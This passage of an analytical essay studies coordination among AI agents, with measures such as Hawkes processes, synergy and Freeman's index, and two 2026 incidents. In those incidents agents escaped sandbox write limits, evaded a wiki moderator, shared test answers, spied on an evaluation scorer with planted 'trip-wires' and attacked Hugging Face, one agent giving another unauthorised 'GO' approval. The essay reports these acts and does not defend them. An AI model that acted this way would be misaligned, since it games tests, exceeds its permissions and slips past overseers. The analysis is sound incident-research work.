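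*Instant Software Factories* (2026) describes a practical system in which a developer gives a coding agent a 1,400-word prompt that sets up a group of scheduled agents in eight roles. Their runs keep no memory except a shared board. Some agents look for problems and report them, others propose fixes, and others review the fixes before they take effect. A report on the board counts as stigmergy once it leads another agent to write a fix it would not otherwise have written. The group isn't strictly self-organised, though, because the initial prompt sets its roles.

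### What timing can show

Someone who can see only the times of posts might ask whether each post makes further posts more likely. The usual tool for this is the *Hawkes process*, a statistical model in which events can trigger other events. Seismologists use it for aftershocks, and social scientists use it for cascades of posts. In its simplest form, the expected rate of posting at time *t* is

λ(t) = μ + Σ φ(t − tᵢ)

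where the sum covers every earlier post, at times tᵢ. The background rate μ represents posts that occur independently. The function φ describes how much an earlier post raises the rate, usually by an amount that fades with time. *A Tutorial on Hawkes Processes for Events in Social Media* (2017) calls the independent posts "immigrants" and the posts they trigger "offspring". Offspring can have offspring of their own.

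The *branching ratio*, *n*, is the average number of posts that one post triggers directly. If *n* is below 1, each chain of responses dies out, while above 1 it may grow without limit. *Field master equation theory of the self-excited Hawkes process* (2020) notes that *n* can also be read as the fraction of all events that earlier events triggered. Suppose a wiki receives two independent posts an hour and *n* is 0.75. Each independent post leads on average to 0.75 further posts, then 0.56, then 0.42 and so on, for a total of four including itself. The wiki would average eight posts an hour, six of them responses.

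Agents that share a schedule can produce a high estimated branching ratio even if none of them responds to another. If 100 agents wake on the hour and 40 of them post within a few minutes, a model with a constant background rate attributes the burst to posts triggering one another, even though the schedule triggered them all.

An analyst who knows the schedule can let the background rate rise at the scheduled times. *Identifying exogenous and endogenous activity in social media* (2018) presents a method that uses the precise times of events to separate activity with outside causes from activity that users generate among themselves. But agents that act only when a schedule wakes them will also respond to one another on that schedule. If one agent files a report at nine and another proposes a fix at ten, the timing is the same whether the second agent read the report or found the problem itself.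 An analyst who lets the background rate vary too freely could also mistake real responses for background activity.

The simple model has other limits. It doesn't distinguish between one agent replying to another and one agent posting a single message in three parts. And because φ can't be negative, an earlier post in the model can never make a later one less likely. The model would therefore miss agents that leave a page alone because they see it is finished, though this sort of influence divides up work. Manski's warning about timing also applies, because researchers can infer influence from the order of events only if they know how long influence takes to act, and they usually just assume a delay.

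### More than the sum of the parts

Like majority voting, averaging can improve on a single agent's answer without any contact between agents. If one answer is 20 too high and another is 20 too low, their average is exactly right. In *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, Brenne and Meske (2026) put eight estimation problems to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using 960 prompts in total. Combining the answers reduced the average percentage error by as much as 37 percentage points. Brenne and Meske call these collections of answers "LLM swarms", but the improvement came from aggregation, since no answer influenced another.

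Synergy is a more specific claim. In information theory, it means that several sources together provide information about something that none of them provides alone. Suppose two agents each hold a random digit, either 0 or 1, and a door opens only if the digits differ. You need both digits to know whether the door will open, because one digit alone gives you no information about it.

The agents in this example haven't influenced each other either, because each got its digit at random. A measurement of synergy therefore can't replace evidence of influence, and anyone who claims that agents produced something by working together needs both.

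### Riedl's guessing game

Christoph Riedl tried to measure synergy among language-model agents in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025), a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. In the main experiment, ten agents each chose a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round, they learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

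The game is difficult because ten agents with the same strategy get stuck. Suppose the target is 108 and every agent searches by halving the remaining range. They guess 25 each, then 12, and both totals are too high. After narrowing the range further, they find that 10 each gives 100, which is too low, and 11 each gives 110, which is too high. To reach 108, eight of them have to guess 11 and the other two have to guess 10, but they have no way to agree on who guesses which.

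Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents under each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended the halving strategy. The persona prompt added a character for each agent, such as a Serbian quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third prompt included the personas and told agents to consider what the others might guess and adjust their own guesses to complement them. One agent given the third prompt reasoned that if others picked 9 or 10, "my 8 will help cover the lower part safely".

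#### Splitting up the information

The analysis relies on *mutual information*, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Time-delayed* mutual information measures how much the present says about the future, in this case the next round. Riedl recorded how far each agent's guess was from an equal share of the target, and reduced this to "high" or "low". For a pair of agents, *i* and *j*, the information that their present guesses give about their next guesses breaks down into four parts:

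I = Uᵢ + Uⱼ + Red + Syn

Uᵢ is the information that only agent *i* provides, and Uⱼ is the information that only agent *j* provides. Red, for redundancy, is the information that either agent provides by itself. Syn, for synergy, is the information they provide only in combination, like the two digits for the door. Riedl measured a group's *emergence capacity* as the median synergy over all pairs of agents in it.

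A second test asks whether the group's error (the total minus the target) predicts its own next value better than the individual agents do:

S = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here Vₜ is the group's error in round *t* and Xₖ,ₜ is agent *k*'s guess. A positive score suggests that the whole contains information missing from the individual parts. But the test can miss real synergy because it subtracts redundant information once for each agent that carries it. If all ten agents carry the same half a bit, it subtracts five bits.

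A third measure is how much three agents together reveal about the group's next error, and whether they reveal more than the most informative pair among them.

#### Shuffled controls

Short records can produce positive scores by chance, so Riedl compared the results with shuffled data. One shuffle swaps guesses among the agents within each round, which keeps the total the same but leaves no agent with a consistent role. This tests whether it matters who made which guess. Another shuffle rearranges short blocks of rounds to test whether the order matters.

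Riedl's descriptions of the second shuffle don't quite match. In the main text, it preserves each agent's behaviour over time but breaks the alignment between agents, whereas in the appendix, it moves all the agents' rounds together, which would leave them aligned within each block. Beating this control shows that the order of the rounds mattered, which is a weaker finding than coordination between agents. Riedl also removed trends over time, and separately compared the groups with simulated agents that mechanically halve the range. Those agents generally solved the game only when the target was divisible by the number of players.

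#### What the prompts changed

Tested individually, about 3.5% of the groups passed the test based on the group's error, fewer than the roughly 5% expected to pass by chance. Taken together, the groups' results were extremely unlikely without some effect (p < 10⁻¹⁶). This can happen if many groups lean slightly in the same direction. The combined result is evidence of a weak general tendency, but it doesn't identify any particular group as synergistic. More groups, about 32%, passed the emergence-capacity test.

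| | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups passing the emergence-capacity test | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Group-error test across all groups, p | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents predict the next group error, p | 0.97 | 0.85 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

The prompt about other agents made the groups much more predictable from their members' guesses, and agents differed more consistently from one another. Yet it produced the fewest groups with significant emergence capacity, and three agents together gave little or no information beyond what the best pair gave. Riedl attributes this to the agents aligning with the shared feedback rather than forming more complicated relationships. The prompt seems to have improved alignment more clearly than it increased synergy.

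Some results depended on the method. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed simple time trends, groups with the plain and persona prompts passed the emergence-capacity test, but groups told to think about others did not (p = 0.99). In a comparison with the mechanical agents, only the groups told to think about others passed (p = 0.025).

None of the prompts significantly changed how often GPT-4.1 groups won. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both did better (p = 0.014). Riedl interprets this to mean that agents need to share a goal and contribute different things. In a separate analysis, the prompt about others might have improved performance by increasing synergy, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.053).

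Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash groups won 60% of games with the plain prompt, 75% with personas and 71% when also prompted to think about others. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B won 11%, 14% and 5.5%. Qwen3 sometimes reasoned in endless loops about what the others might be doing, until Riedl told it to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering. All the models showed some emergence capacity when Riedl combined their groups, but their results on the group-error test were mixed.

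#### Applying the measures elsewhere

The agents in this game were bound to influence one another, because changing one guess changes the total, which can change the feedback everyone receives. Riedl was therefore studying what form the influence took, while an investigator looking at a wiki must first find out whether there was any. The agents' behavior also had a strong common cause, since they ran on the same model and received the same feedback each round.

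*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) uses Riedl's experiment as an example of how to test claims that a group is more than the sum of its parts. That test requires comparable data from every agent in every round and a clear measure of the group's result, but agents on a public website arrive at different times, work on different tasks and write free text. An analyst could turn their posts into numbers, but the result might then depend mostly on the conversion method. Rerunning some of the agents with particular posts removed would be a more direct test, if the company that ran them still had the models and transcripts.

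## The German wiki case, May to July 2026

DseWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for programmers. People had edited it only 20 times in the decade before AI agents started writing on it in May 2026. By early July, the agents had left about 18,000 posts there and on some related sites, including test answers, requests for help and ways around their sandbox restrictions.

Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published the posts on 4 September in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. At first, only circumstantial evidence connected the agents to OpenAI. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* that about half the agents had names suggesting a link to the company. Much of the traffic came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses, and OpenAI employees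 appeared to have visited the wiki repeatedly. The next day, OpenAI confirmed that "our agents wrote to several internet sites". Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the full statement.

The statement established who ran the agents, but not how many there were or whether they worked together. OpenAI called the incident an instance of misalignment, meaning that the agents hadn't behaved as people intended. Nolan notes in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) that the company didn't reveal what it had known or when. The European Commission had received an incident report about the wiki from OpenAI, but wouldn't tell reporters when it arrived.

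### Timed questions

The agents had to look up numbers on public statistics websites, usually in five rounds. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds to answer the first question and then waited 43 and a half minutes for the second. It could search the web and run experiments while it waited, but it didn't know what the next question would be.

Other agents often knew what an agent would be asked next. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, explain that each new question was a variation of the one before, and that many runs received the same task at about the same time. An agent on its fourth question could therefore tell agents on their second which questions were coming and how it had answered them. OpenAI apparently meant the agents to read the web without writing to it, but the agents found they could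 also write to some old wikis.

The table lists the main events, with most of the dates taken from *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. The source for the moderator's first deletions is Willison (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, and the source for the link posters of 18 June is De Marzo and colleagues.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
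| 24 May | Agents make their first successful edits to DseWiki, posting lists of links |
| 2 June | A volunteer moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them |
| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents start to address one another |
| 18 June | Agents using 753 names post links to a government data set |
| 19 June | An agent makes a backup page to outlast the deletions |
| 20 June | An agent posts a way around a network restriction, and another reports using it 14 minutes later |
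| 21 June | Network addresses linked to OpenAI first visit the wiki |
| 22 June | The agents abruptly stop editing |
| 26 June | 33 addresses linked to OpenAI visit the wiki |
| 1–2 July | Agents make a last flurry of edits, on a different topic |

Willison reports about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. The public data contain 14,591 saved edits in all, so the three weeks before that surge and the flurry in July together account for only about 1,600. Most of what people have written about the case therefore describes that one week.

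### The link lists before 16 June

Separate visits explain the early posts fairly well. The agents posted lists of external links that were useful for their tasks. An agent that could save a page on DseWiki could conveniently keep its links there during a run, without necessarily intending anyone else to read them. De Marzo and colleagues found that neither the link posters of late May nor the larger group on 18 June ever wrote on a page about one of the timed tasks. These agents had no rounds to complete and no other runs to help.

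But a list of links is also what an agent might leave for others. An investigator could test for this by looking for later agents that used a link too long and unusual to have come from anywhere but the list. Nobody seems to have published such a match for the period before 16 June, so the early posts look like an aggregation with a common cause, since all the agents probably came from one company and had similar research to do.

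The main difficulty for this reading is that the agents edited the wikis on 26 of the 30 days up to 22 June, although each run began in a fresh sandbox with no memory of the previous ones.

### How did they all find the same wiki?

Copies of one model may have looked for the same kind of site and tried the candidates in the same order. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* argues that DseWiki was early on the agents' list. A test by the researchers who found the posts gives this some support. They asked Kimi K3, a model from Moonshot AI, which old forums and wikis an agent might be able to write to, and its answer put DseWiki's type of software second among the wikis. However, other sites use the same software, so this only partly explains why the agents chose one obscure German wiki.

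Willison suggests that training may have taught the model to go to DseWiki. In reinforcement learning, a developer scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make what it did in successful attempts more likely. If runs that used DseWiki scored better, later versions of the model might have gone there without searching. Willison asks OpenAI to confirm or deny this.

The conjecture can be true only if the timed tasks were part of training. De Marzo and colleagues describe them as tests, but Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and Larsen aren't sure whether they were training or tests.

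Even if Willison is right, the conjecture supports separate visits less than it seems to. Training would encourage visits to the wiki only if they tended to raise an agent's score. An agent's own saved links might have raised its score a little, but other agents' answers would probably have raised it much more. So agents may have arrived separately in June because earlier agents had already helped one another there.

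The earlier runs would then have influenced the later ones through the model, whereas ordinary stigmergy works through traces left in the environment. Wiping the wiki would remove the answers, but new agents would still go there to look for them.

OpenAI could test the conjecture by running versions of the model from before 24 May and from mid-June in sandboxes with no outside connection, and recording which addresses each tried to reach. If only the later version tried to reach DseWiki, training would be the likely reason.

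The burst of activity in July doesn't resolve the question. The typical name was active for only about two hours, so nearly all the June runs must have ended by then, yet new agents with a different topic still went to the wiki. They could have learned its location in training or found it the same way the first agents did. Once there, they could probably still read many of the June posts, because the moderator had deleted only a small share of the pages by 22 June.

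### Questions, answers and a backup page

The evidence that the agents influenced one another is much better from 16 June onwards. They asked for answers, pooled results and addressed other agents by name. Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, quotes a post signed by CohortAgentB: "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort". R3 is the third round of a task, and a cohort is a set of runs that received the same task at about the same time. In another case, an agent apparently accepted a worse result on its own task to pass information to an agent that had fallen behind.

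The strongest piece of evidence comes from 20 June, when one agent posted a way around a network restriction and another reported 14 minutes later that it had used the technique successfully. The second agent had probably read the first agent's post, because the technique depended on specific technical details that two agents were unlikely to work out separately in so short a time. Independent discovery is still possible, since copies of one model in identical sandboxes may well try similar things.

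It is harder to tell whether the backup page shows coordination. On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It created a page whose title began with ZZZ and left a notice telling readers to go there if the original was deleted. The agent was responding to the moderator, not to another agent, although it obviously wrote the notice for others to read. The notice would count as coordination only if later agents moved to the backup page because of it.

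Import AI raises the concern that more capable agents will increasingly set up their own communication systems and form an "ad hoc collective". The agents on the task pages fit this description quite well. They seem to have had a shared workspace, since at least some of them acted on what they found there. There is no public evidence that a leader or a program assigned the work, though an outsider can't rule out that the agents were prompted to cooperate.

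But many of the names that appeared during the surge have no known connection to any of this. The 753 names that posted links on 18 June make up about a quarter of all names in the data. Their posts look like the May lists, and the evidence that they were responding to anyone is just as weak. A headline figure of thousands of colluding agents would include these names.

### Meeting without an arrangement

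Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, built a simplified version of the wiki to study how copies of one model end up at the same wiki page. Between 2 and 128 copies of a model took the same four-question quiz, and each copy had the answers to only two of the questions. The missing answers were random numbers, so no copy could know them from its training. The copies could post on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy had to type the exact title of another copy's page to read it. The prompt prohibited sharing answers and did not mention that the other participants were copies of the same model.

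The copies often found one another anyway. For example, copies of Qwen3-8B used the wording of the question as the page title about half the time. When copies needed another copy's answer, they found and used one 17% of the time in groups of two and 56% of the time in groups of 128, averaged over five models.

For groups of up to 16, Tan and colleagues could predict these rates quite accurately from how each model behaved in pairs, assuming that the copies acted independently. In larger groups, most models shared more answers than predicted, partly because copies responded to what others had written. Gemma 3 27B, for instance, posted its answers more often after reading a longer page, and a further experiment showed that the page caused the increase.

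Page titles on DseWiki, such as DataUSAConstructionWageLive, nearly describe a task, so two agents could easily have chosen the same one without contact. But if the second agent used an answer it found on the page, the first agent had influenced it, even if they had arrived independently. The experiment also suggests how activity could grow once a page becomes busy, even if the number of agents stays the same. None of the five models came from OpenAI, though, and DseWiki had a list of recent edits that made it easier for agents to find one another.

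Murtuza found that agents using 53 different names recreated pages the moderator had deleted, and treats this as persistence. Some may have been restoring a page they wanted back, but others could have been newcomers who picked the obvious title for their task without knowing the page had existed.

### What the edit history shows

De Marzo and colleagues tried to measure how much the agents copied from one another. They focused on 1,201 names (not necessarily 1,201 agents) used to write on at least one task page. The data include the full text of each page after every saved edit, so they could reconstruct what an agent could have seen before it posted.

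The agents seem to have copied whatever was most visible. When an agent added to an existing page that was new to it, that page was among the last 100 entries on the list of recent edits 89% of the time. A page with a fifth of those entries had roughly a one in five chance of being chosen. Similarly, if a word such as "Scout" appeared in a fifth of the last 30 names, about a fifth of newcomers also used it in theirs. When the page favoured one wording and recent edits elsewhere favoured another, agents followed the page 72% of the time.

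De Marzo and colleagues then simulated agents that either created a page or picked one of the last 100 entries at random, regardless of the page's topic or usefulness. In the simulation, 8.4% of pages attracted at least ten names, compared with 9.7% on the real wiki.

These results are consistent with copying, but many could also have occurred without it if OpenAI launched the agents together. Suppose 50 runs of one task started at noon. The page for that task would soon fill the list of recent edits, and the next runs of the task would write there too, because it was the right page for them. If their prompts all gave the same date, the agents might all put the same month in their names. Shalizi and Thomas described this problem, and here the unrecorded trait is the launch schedule.

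The terms that agents coined on the wiki are better evidence. Some agents called the fourth round "R4" and others called it "#4". Agents that saw only "#4" on the page wrote "R4" 5% of the time. The page had less effect on the model's existing habits, as agents that saw only "confirmed" in lower case still wrote it in capitals 14% of the time. It would be odd for separate visitors to match the page so closely, unless the prompts for different tasks used different labels.

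If the agents did copy one another in this way, whoever wrote first on a page strongly influenced later visitors without having any authority over them. De Marzo and colleagues worry that an outsider could steer such a population just by posting early. Shared conventions could have emerged from agents responding to whatever was nearby, much as they do in a swarm under the strict definition.

Murtuza, using the same data, counted how many pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours involved two different names, then shuffled the names among the edits to see what chance would produce. In the main analysis, 88.55% of 27,162 pairs involved different names, significantly fewer than in the shuffled data. Agents therefore tended to make several edits in a row to one page. This isn't evidence against influence, because an agent that posts five times in a row may be answering five questions.

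An earlier version of Murtuza's test seemed to show strong coordination between agents, but the program had left out every pair with the same name before the test began, which guaranteed the result.

Murtuza also classified 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the total, as communication because they contained words such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer" or similar signs. Murtuza checked 132 of these edits and found at least one strong indicator in each, but the program had selected them using much the same terms. The figure is a reasonable estimate of how often agents wrote as if to others, but it doesn't measure how often anyone read the messages or acted on them.

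### Why the activity stopped

OpenAI probably ended the surge. Agents stopped editing the day after addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki, and many more such addresses visited on 26 June. Alternatively, a batch of tasks may have happened to finish on 22 June.

If OpenAI did stop the runs, the agents depended on the company to keep operating, even though they chose for themselves where to write and whom to help. That dependence wouldn't count against calling them a swarm, since a swarm can run on somebody else's machines.

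Activity may also have continued elsewhere after it stopped on DseWiki. Researchers soon found signs of agents on other sites from before and after the period covered by the original report.

### One population or several?

*OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes some of these sites. Agents made nearly 30 edits to a high school teacher's chemistry wiki between May and July, leaving links to help with tasks. On some simple text-sharing sites, they exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on Iowa cancer statistics. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers had traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most had only a handful of posts, and nobody had yet connected most of the new ones to a particular company.

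Nolan refers to the agents on the text-sharing sites as "the same swarm". That may be right, but the way people found the sites makes it hard to tell. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the wiki data to his own AI agent and told it to look for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. This search finds only sites where the agents resemble those on DseWiki, so the resemblance is not good evidence that the agents were in contact. Copies of one model could choose similar names and phrases without any contact.

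Tan and colleagues found something similar when they put copies of Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 27B on one wiki. Each model preferred different page titles, so copies mostly met others of the same model. Posts on two sites may share a style because the same model was writing on both.

Matching dates can be slightly stronger evidence of a connection between sites. A LessWrong commenter noticed that somebody had used Vanderbilt University's link shortener to link to files from the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 18 June, the same day that hundreds of names on DseWiki were posting links to a government data set. OpenAI may have launched both groups in one batch, but agents in a batch can work without contact.

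Better evidence of a link between sites would be a post on one site that pointed to a page on another, and a visitor who then used it. Until somebody finds such links, it seems safer to treat each site as a separate workspace, though the same company and model may be behind several of them.

Even DseWiki may have contained many small groups instead of one large one. Its task pages covered 41 families of tasks, and 88% of all pages had no links from other pages. An agent working on construction wages had little reason to read about cancer statistics. Naming fashions seem to have spread through the list of recent edits and could have linked these groups, but a shared naming habit is a fairly weak form of cooperation.

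The agents on OpenAI's package server were probably a separate group from the wiki agents, and the researchers who found the wiki posts think so too. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Reuters that the wiki activity wasn't related to the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI dates the first message on the package server to 12 May, only one day after agents first tried to edit a public wiki. Mowshowitz (2026, *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*) thinks the wiki explains why the package-server agents began their messages with "zz". But starting a name with Z is a familiar way to put it last in a list, so two groups of agents could have thought of it independently.

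### The missing records

The public data show what the agents wrote, but not what they read, why they posted or how OpenAI launched them.

| Missing record | What it could settle |
|---|---|
| The agents' reasoning | Whether the link lists were private notes or messages to others |
| The number and times of launches | Whether the jump on 16 June came from more runs or from a larger share of runs finding the wiki |
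| The agents' prompts | Whether anybody told them to share information, or gave them labels such as "R4" |
| The pages each run opened | Whether agents had read the names, terms and answers that they seem to have copied |
| Training records and older versions of the model | Whether training taught the model to go to DseWiki |
| A list matching runs to names and sites | How many agents took part, and whether any of them used more than one site |

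OpenAI is the most likely to have these records, if it kept them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers retain this kind of information and give it to investigators on request. For the package-server case, METR (2026) reports having transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. But Mowshowitz points out that METR's investigation covered a period starting on 26 June, four days after the surge on the wiki had ended.

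On 16 September, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will investigate and disclose such behaviour. The company also published six reports on behaviour from the previous six months. To show that one wiki agent had influenced another, OpenAI would probably need to release only the transcripts of two runs from 20 June, the one that posted the network technique and the one that reported using it.

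## The package-server case, July 2026

Investigators of OpenAI's internal package server had many of the kinds of records that are missing for the German wiki. Wijk and colleagues worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning. Their report came out on 26 August, alongside a technical report from OpenAI and the company's shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

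The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skills. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called the flag. Some tasks are impossible because the flaw doesn't give access to the flag. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

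OpenAI provided the server so that agents could install software packages, but on 8 July some of them found that they could use it to leave messages. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They thought this wouldn't be enough, because they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and expected a scoring program to check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, but the group spent much of its effort over the next few days trying to get past one. The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to learn how the scoring worked.

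### What OpenAI decided and what it didn't

OpenAI launched the runs, gave the agents their original tasks and decided how much computing each could use. It intended the agents to work in isolation, and nobody there chose their partners or told them to make contact. The agent that started the main board had already concluded that its task was impossible when it noticed other agents using the server. It reasoned that they "may solve same or related tasks", and its first message asked for ideas.

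OpenAI's training makes this less clear-cut. The company teaches its models to delegate work to other agents and to talk to them through an official tool. The unreleased research model behind most of the activity was trained for persistence and collaboration between agents, among other things. OpenAI found that during training, agents without the tool sometimes came across notes that other agents had left in shared systems, and started using those systems to communicate. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one of the training runs that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

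Wijk and colleagues mention one researcher's point that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they treated requests on the board as instructions. Wijk and colleagues weren't allowed to investigate how the behaviour arose. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't mean that OpenAI had asked for the contact. A company that trains its staff to work in teams hasn't told them to confer during an individual exam. The training does make it less surprising that so many agents joined in, and it is a cause they all shared.

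The agents' behaviour also depended on the software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions from OpenAI's products instead of the lighter ones used to test research models. OpenAI therefore had a lot of influence over what its agents did, even where it hadn't foreseen the result. But the experiment measured attacks on infrastructure, and the agents might still have contacted one another under the stricter instructions.

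OpenAI could have stopped the runs at any time. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found that ExploitGym agents were using the server as a message board, but the on-call team advised there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI rebuilt the server in early July, which happened to clear the board, and resumed testing on 7 July. The monitoring system that reads models' reasoning wasn't running on these tests. OpenAI estimates the system's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. The company began stopping the tests only after another alert on 19 July. Until then the agents had a great deal of practical freedom, but only because the people who could have stopped them didn't realise what was going on.

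Agents that are independent of their developer may still depend on one another. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems because its task didn't cover them. Another agent, which had no authority to give permission, then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first carried on, reasoning that "GO authorization arrived!" Others refused to take part. One read on the board about the attack, called it "clearly unethical" and decided not to join. The agents could therefore turn down a request, although most of them didn't.

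### Freeman's centralisation index

If agents took instructions from one another, it matters whether the instructions came from one place. The sociologist Linton Freeman published a standard measure of this in the late 1970s. Count how many other members each member is linked to, and call this number dᵢ for member *i* and d_max for the best-connected member. In a group of *n* members, the index is

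C = Σ(d_max − dᵢ) / ((n − 1)(n − 2))

The numerator adds up how far each member falls short of the best-connected one. The denominator is the largest value this sum can have, so the index is always between 0 and 1.

Suppose five agents form a star, in which one central agent exchanges messages with the other four, and those four have no contact with each other. The central agent has four links and the others have one each. Each of the four has three fewer links than the central agent, for a total difference of 12. The denominator is 4 × 3 = 12, so the index is 1. If the five agents form a ring, each has two links, so there is no difference and the index is 0. The index is also 0 if every agent is linked to every other.

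The index can be low even when there is a chain of command. Suppose a boss gives orders to three managers, who each give orders to three workers of their own. Each manager has four links and the boss only three, so the boss doesn't stand out and the index is just 0.21. A better measure for this purpose counts all the agents that each agent's orders reach, directly or through others, and compares those counts in the same way. The boss reaches 12 agents, each manager three and each worker none.

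| Arrangement of 13 agents | Index based on direct links | Index based on everyone reached |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 1 | 1 |
| Boss, three managers and nine workers | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Ring, with each agent passing orders to the next | 0 | 0 |

### Applying the index to the board

Calculating either index for the package server would require a full list of who gave work to whom, which isn't public. However, PHASEONE[big], the successor to the agent that started the board, sent hundreds of assignments, which Wijk and colleagues estimate was about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods.

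Freeman's formula also works with shares. If the busiest agent in a group of *n* sends a fraction *s* of all assignments, the index is (ns − 1)/(n − 1). With 1,200 agents and a share of 10%, the index is about 0.10, assuming nobody else sent more. PHASEONE[big] sent closer to 20% of assignments on 9 July, which would give about 0.20. Its share had fallen to around 5% by 11 July, but other coordinators had become more active by then, so the index may have been higher than 0.05. All these values are much closer to the value for a ring than to the value for a star. They are rough because Wijk and colleagues had to combine two definitions of an assignment.

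Agents that received work from PHASEONE[big] often passed parts of it on, so its direct assignments understate its reach. Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received an assignment that traced back to PHASEONE[big]. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly a half. Even a sixth would be a lot of influence for one agent among 1,200. But the nine include any agent that received just one such assignment in several days, even if it ignored it, so the figure is closer to an upper limit on how many agents PHASEONE[big] directed than to a measure of how much of their work it controlled.

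Most of the messages on the board weren't orders:

| Kind of message, 7–13 July | Number |
|---|---|
| Information or ideas | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Files | 5,161 |
| Coordination, such as plans, claims and holds | 3,810 |
| Automated logs | 3,115 |

Coordination makes up only 5% of the total, but this figure is probably too low. A program sorted the messages by their opening characters. One of the assignments from PHASEONE[big] that Wijk and colleagues quote begins with the code for a reply, so the program would have counted it as information.

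Agents can also influence one another without giving orders. Wijk and colleagues had an AI system rate how much each message changed the behaviour of the agents that read it. The post rated most influential was a bundle of code that other agents could use. Anyone who measured centralisation by assignments alone would miss this influence.

### What the coordinator added

The board was busy before PHASEONE[big] arrived. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. An agent called c03220 suggested within an hour how to work out the flags, and another, V8SAME, later confirmed that it worked. The group therefore made one of its most useful discoveries without PHASEONE[big].

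A later project shows more clearly what a coordinator could add. An agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it could never see how the scoring worked. An agent called 49903 pointed out that a submitting agent could leave behind a small program, a "trip-wire", that would report to the board once the scoring began. Several agents near the end of their budgets tried it on 9 July. Some set off their own trip-wires by accident and had to apologise for the false alarm, but a few got a message through. Then the project largely fizzled out. (When 49903 was about to submit its own answer, it decided that the trip-wire was too risky for its task and deleted it.)

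PHASEONE[big] read the early reports and revived the project. It put one agent after another in charge and told them to recruit volunteers that were running out of budget. Many attempts failed on 10 July. Early the next day an agent called URI23816B agreed to try, and a dozen or more agents offered suggestions or code. URI23816B's trip-wire revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. Nobody had assigned 49903 to have the idea, and the first volunteers had tried it without a manager. But the group had let the project drop, and might well not have resumed it without PHASEONE[big].

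Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face. The agent that founded the board had prompted the search for a way in, and 38148c found working credentials on 10 July. When 38148c made a further breakthrough the next morning and another agent posted a working copy of it, hundreds of agents stopped their other work and joined in. PHASEONE[big] sent some assignments, but the main coordinators were other agents, including JAN183411 and LILY, which divided the work into "lanes" and assigned agents to them.

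Wijk and colleagues had an AI system read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and only 25 as mentioning an assignment from another agent or a division of labour. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these classifications in detail. If they are roughly right, most of the agents joined because they had read about an opportunity and thought it would help, which is closer to how a swarm forms than to how an organisation deploys staff.

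Some of the board's customs also spread without a leader. On the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later 23619E, apparently unaware of this, had the same idea because the main list had become too long. Eight hours after that, another agent inspected a third agent's new inbox and made its own within minutes, noting in its reasoning that it was following a new convention. 23619E may just have been the same model solving the same problem, but the last agent was clearly imitating another.

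### When the coordinators' runs ended

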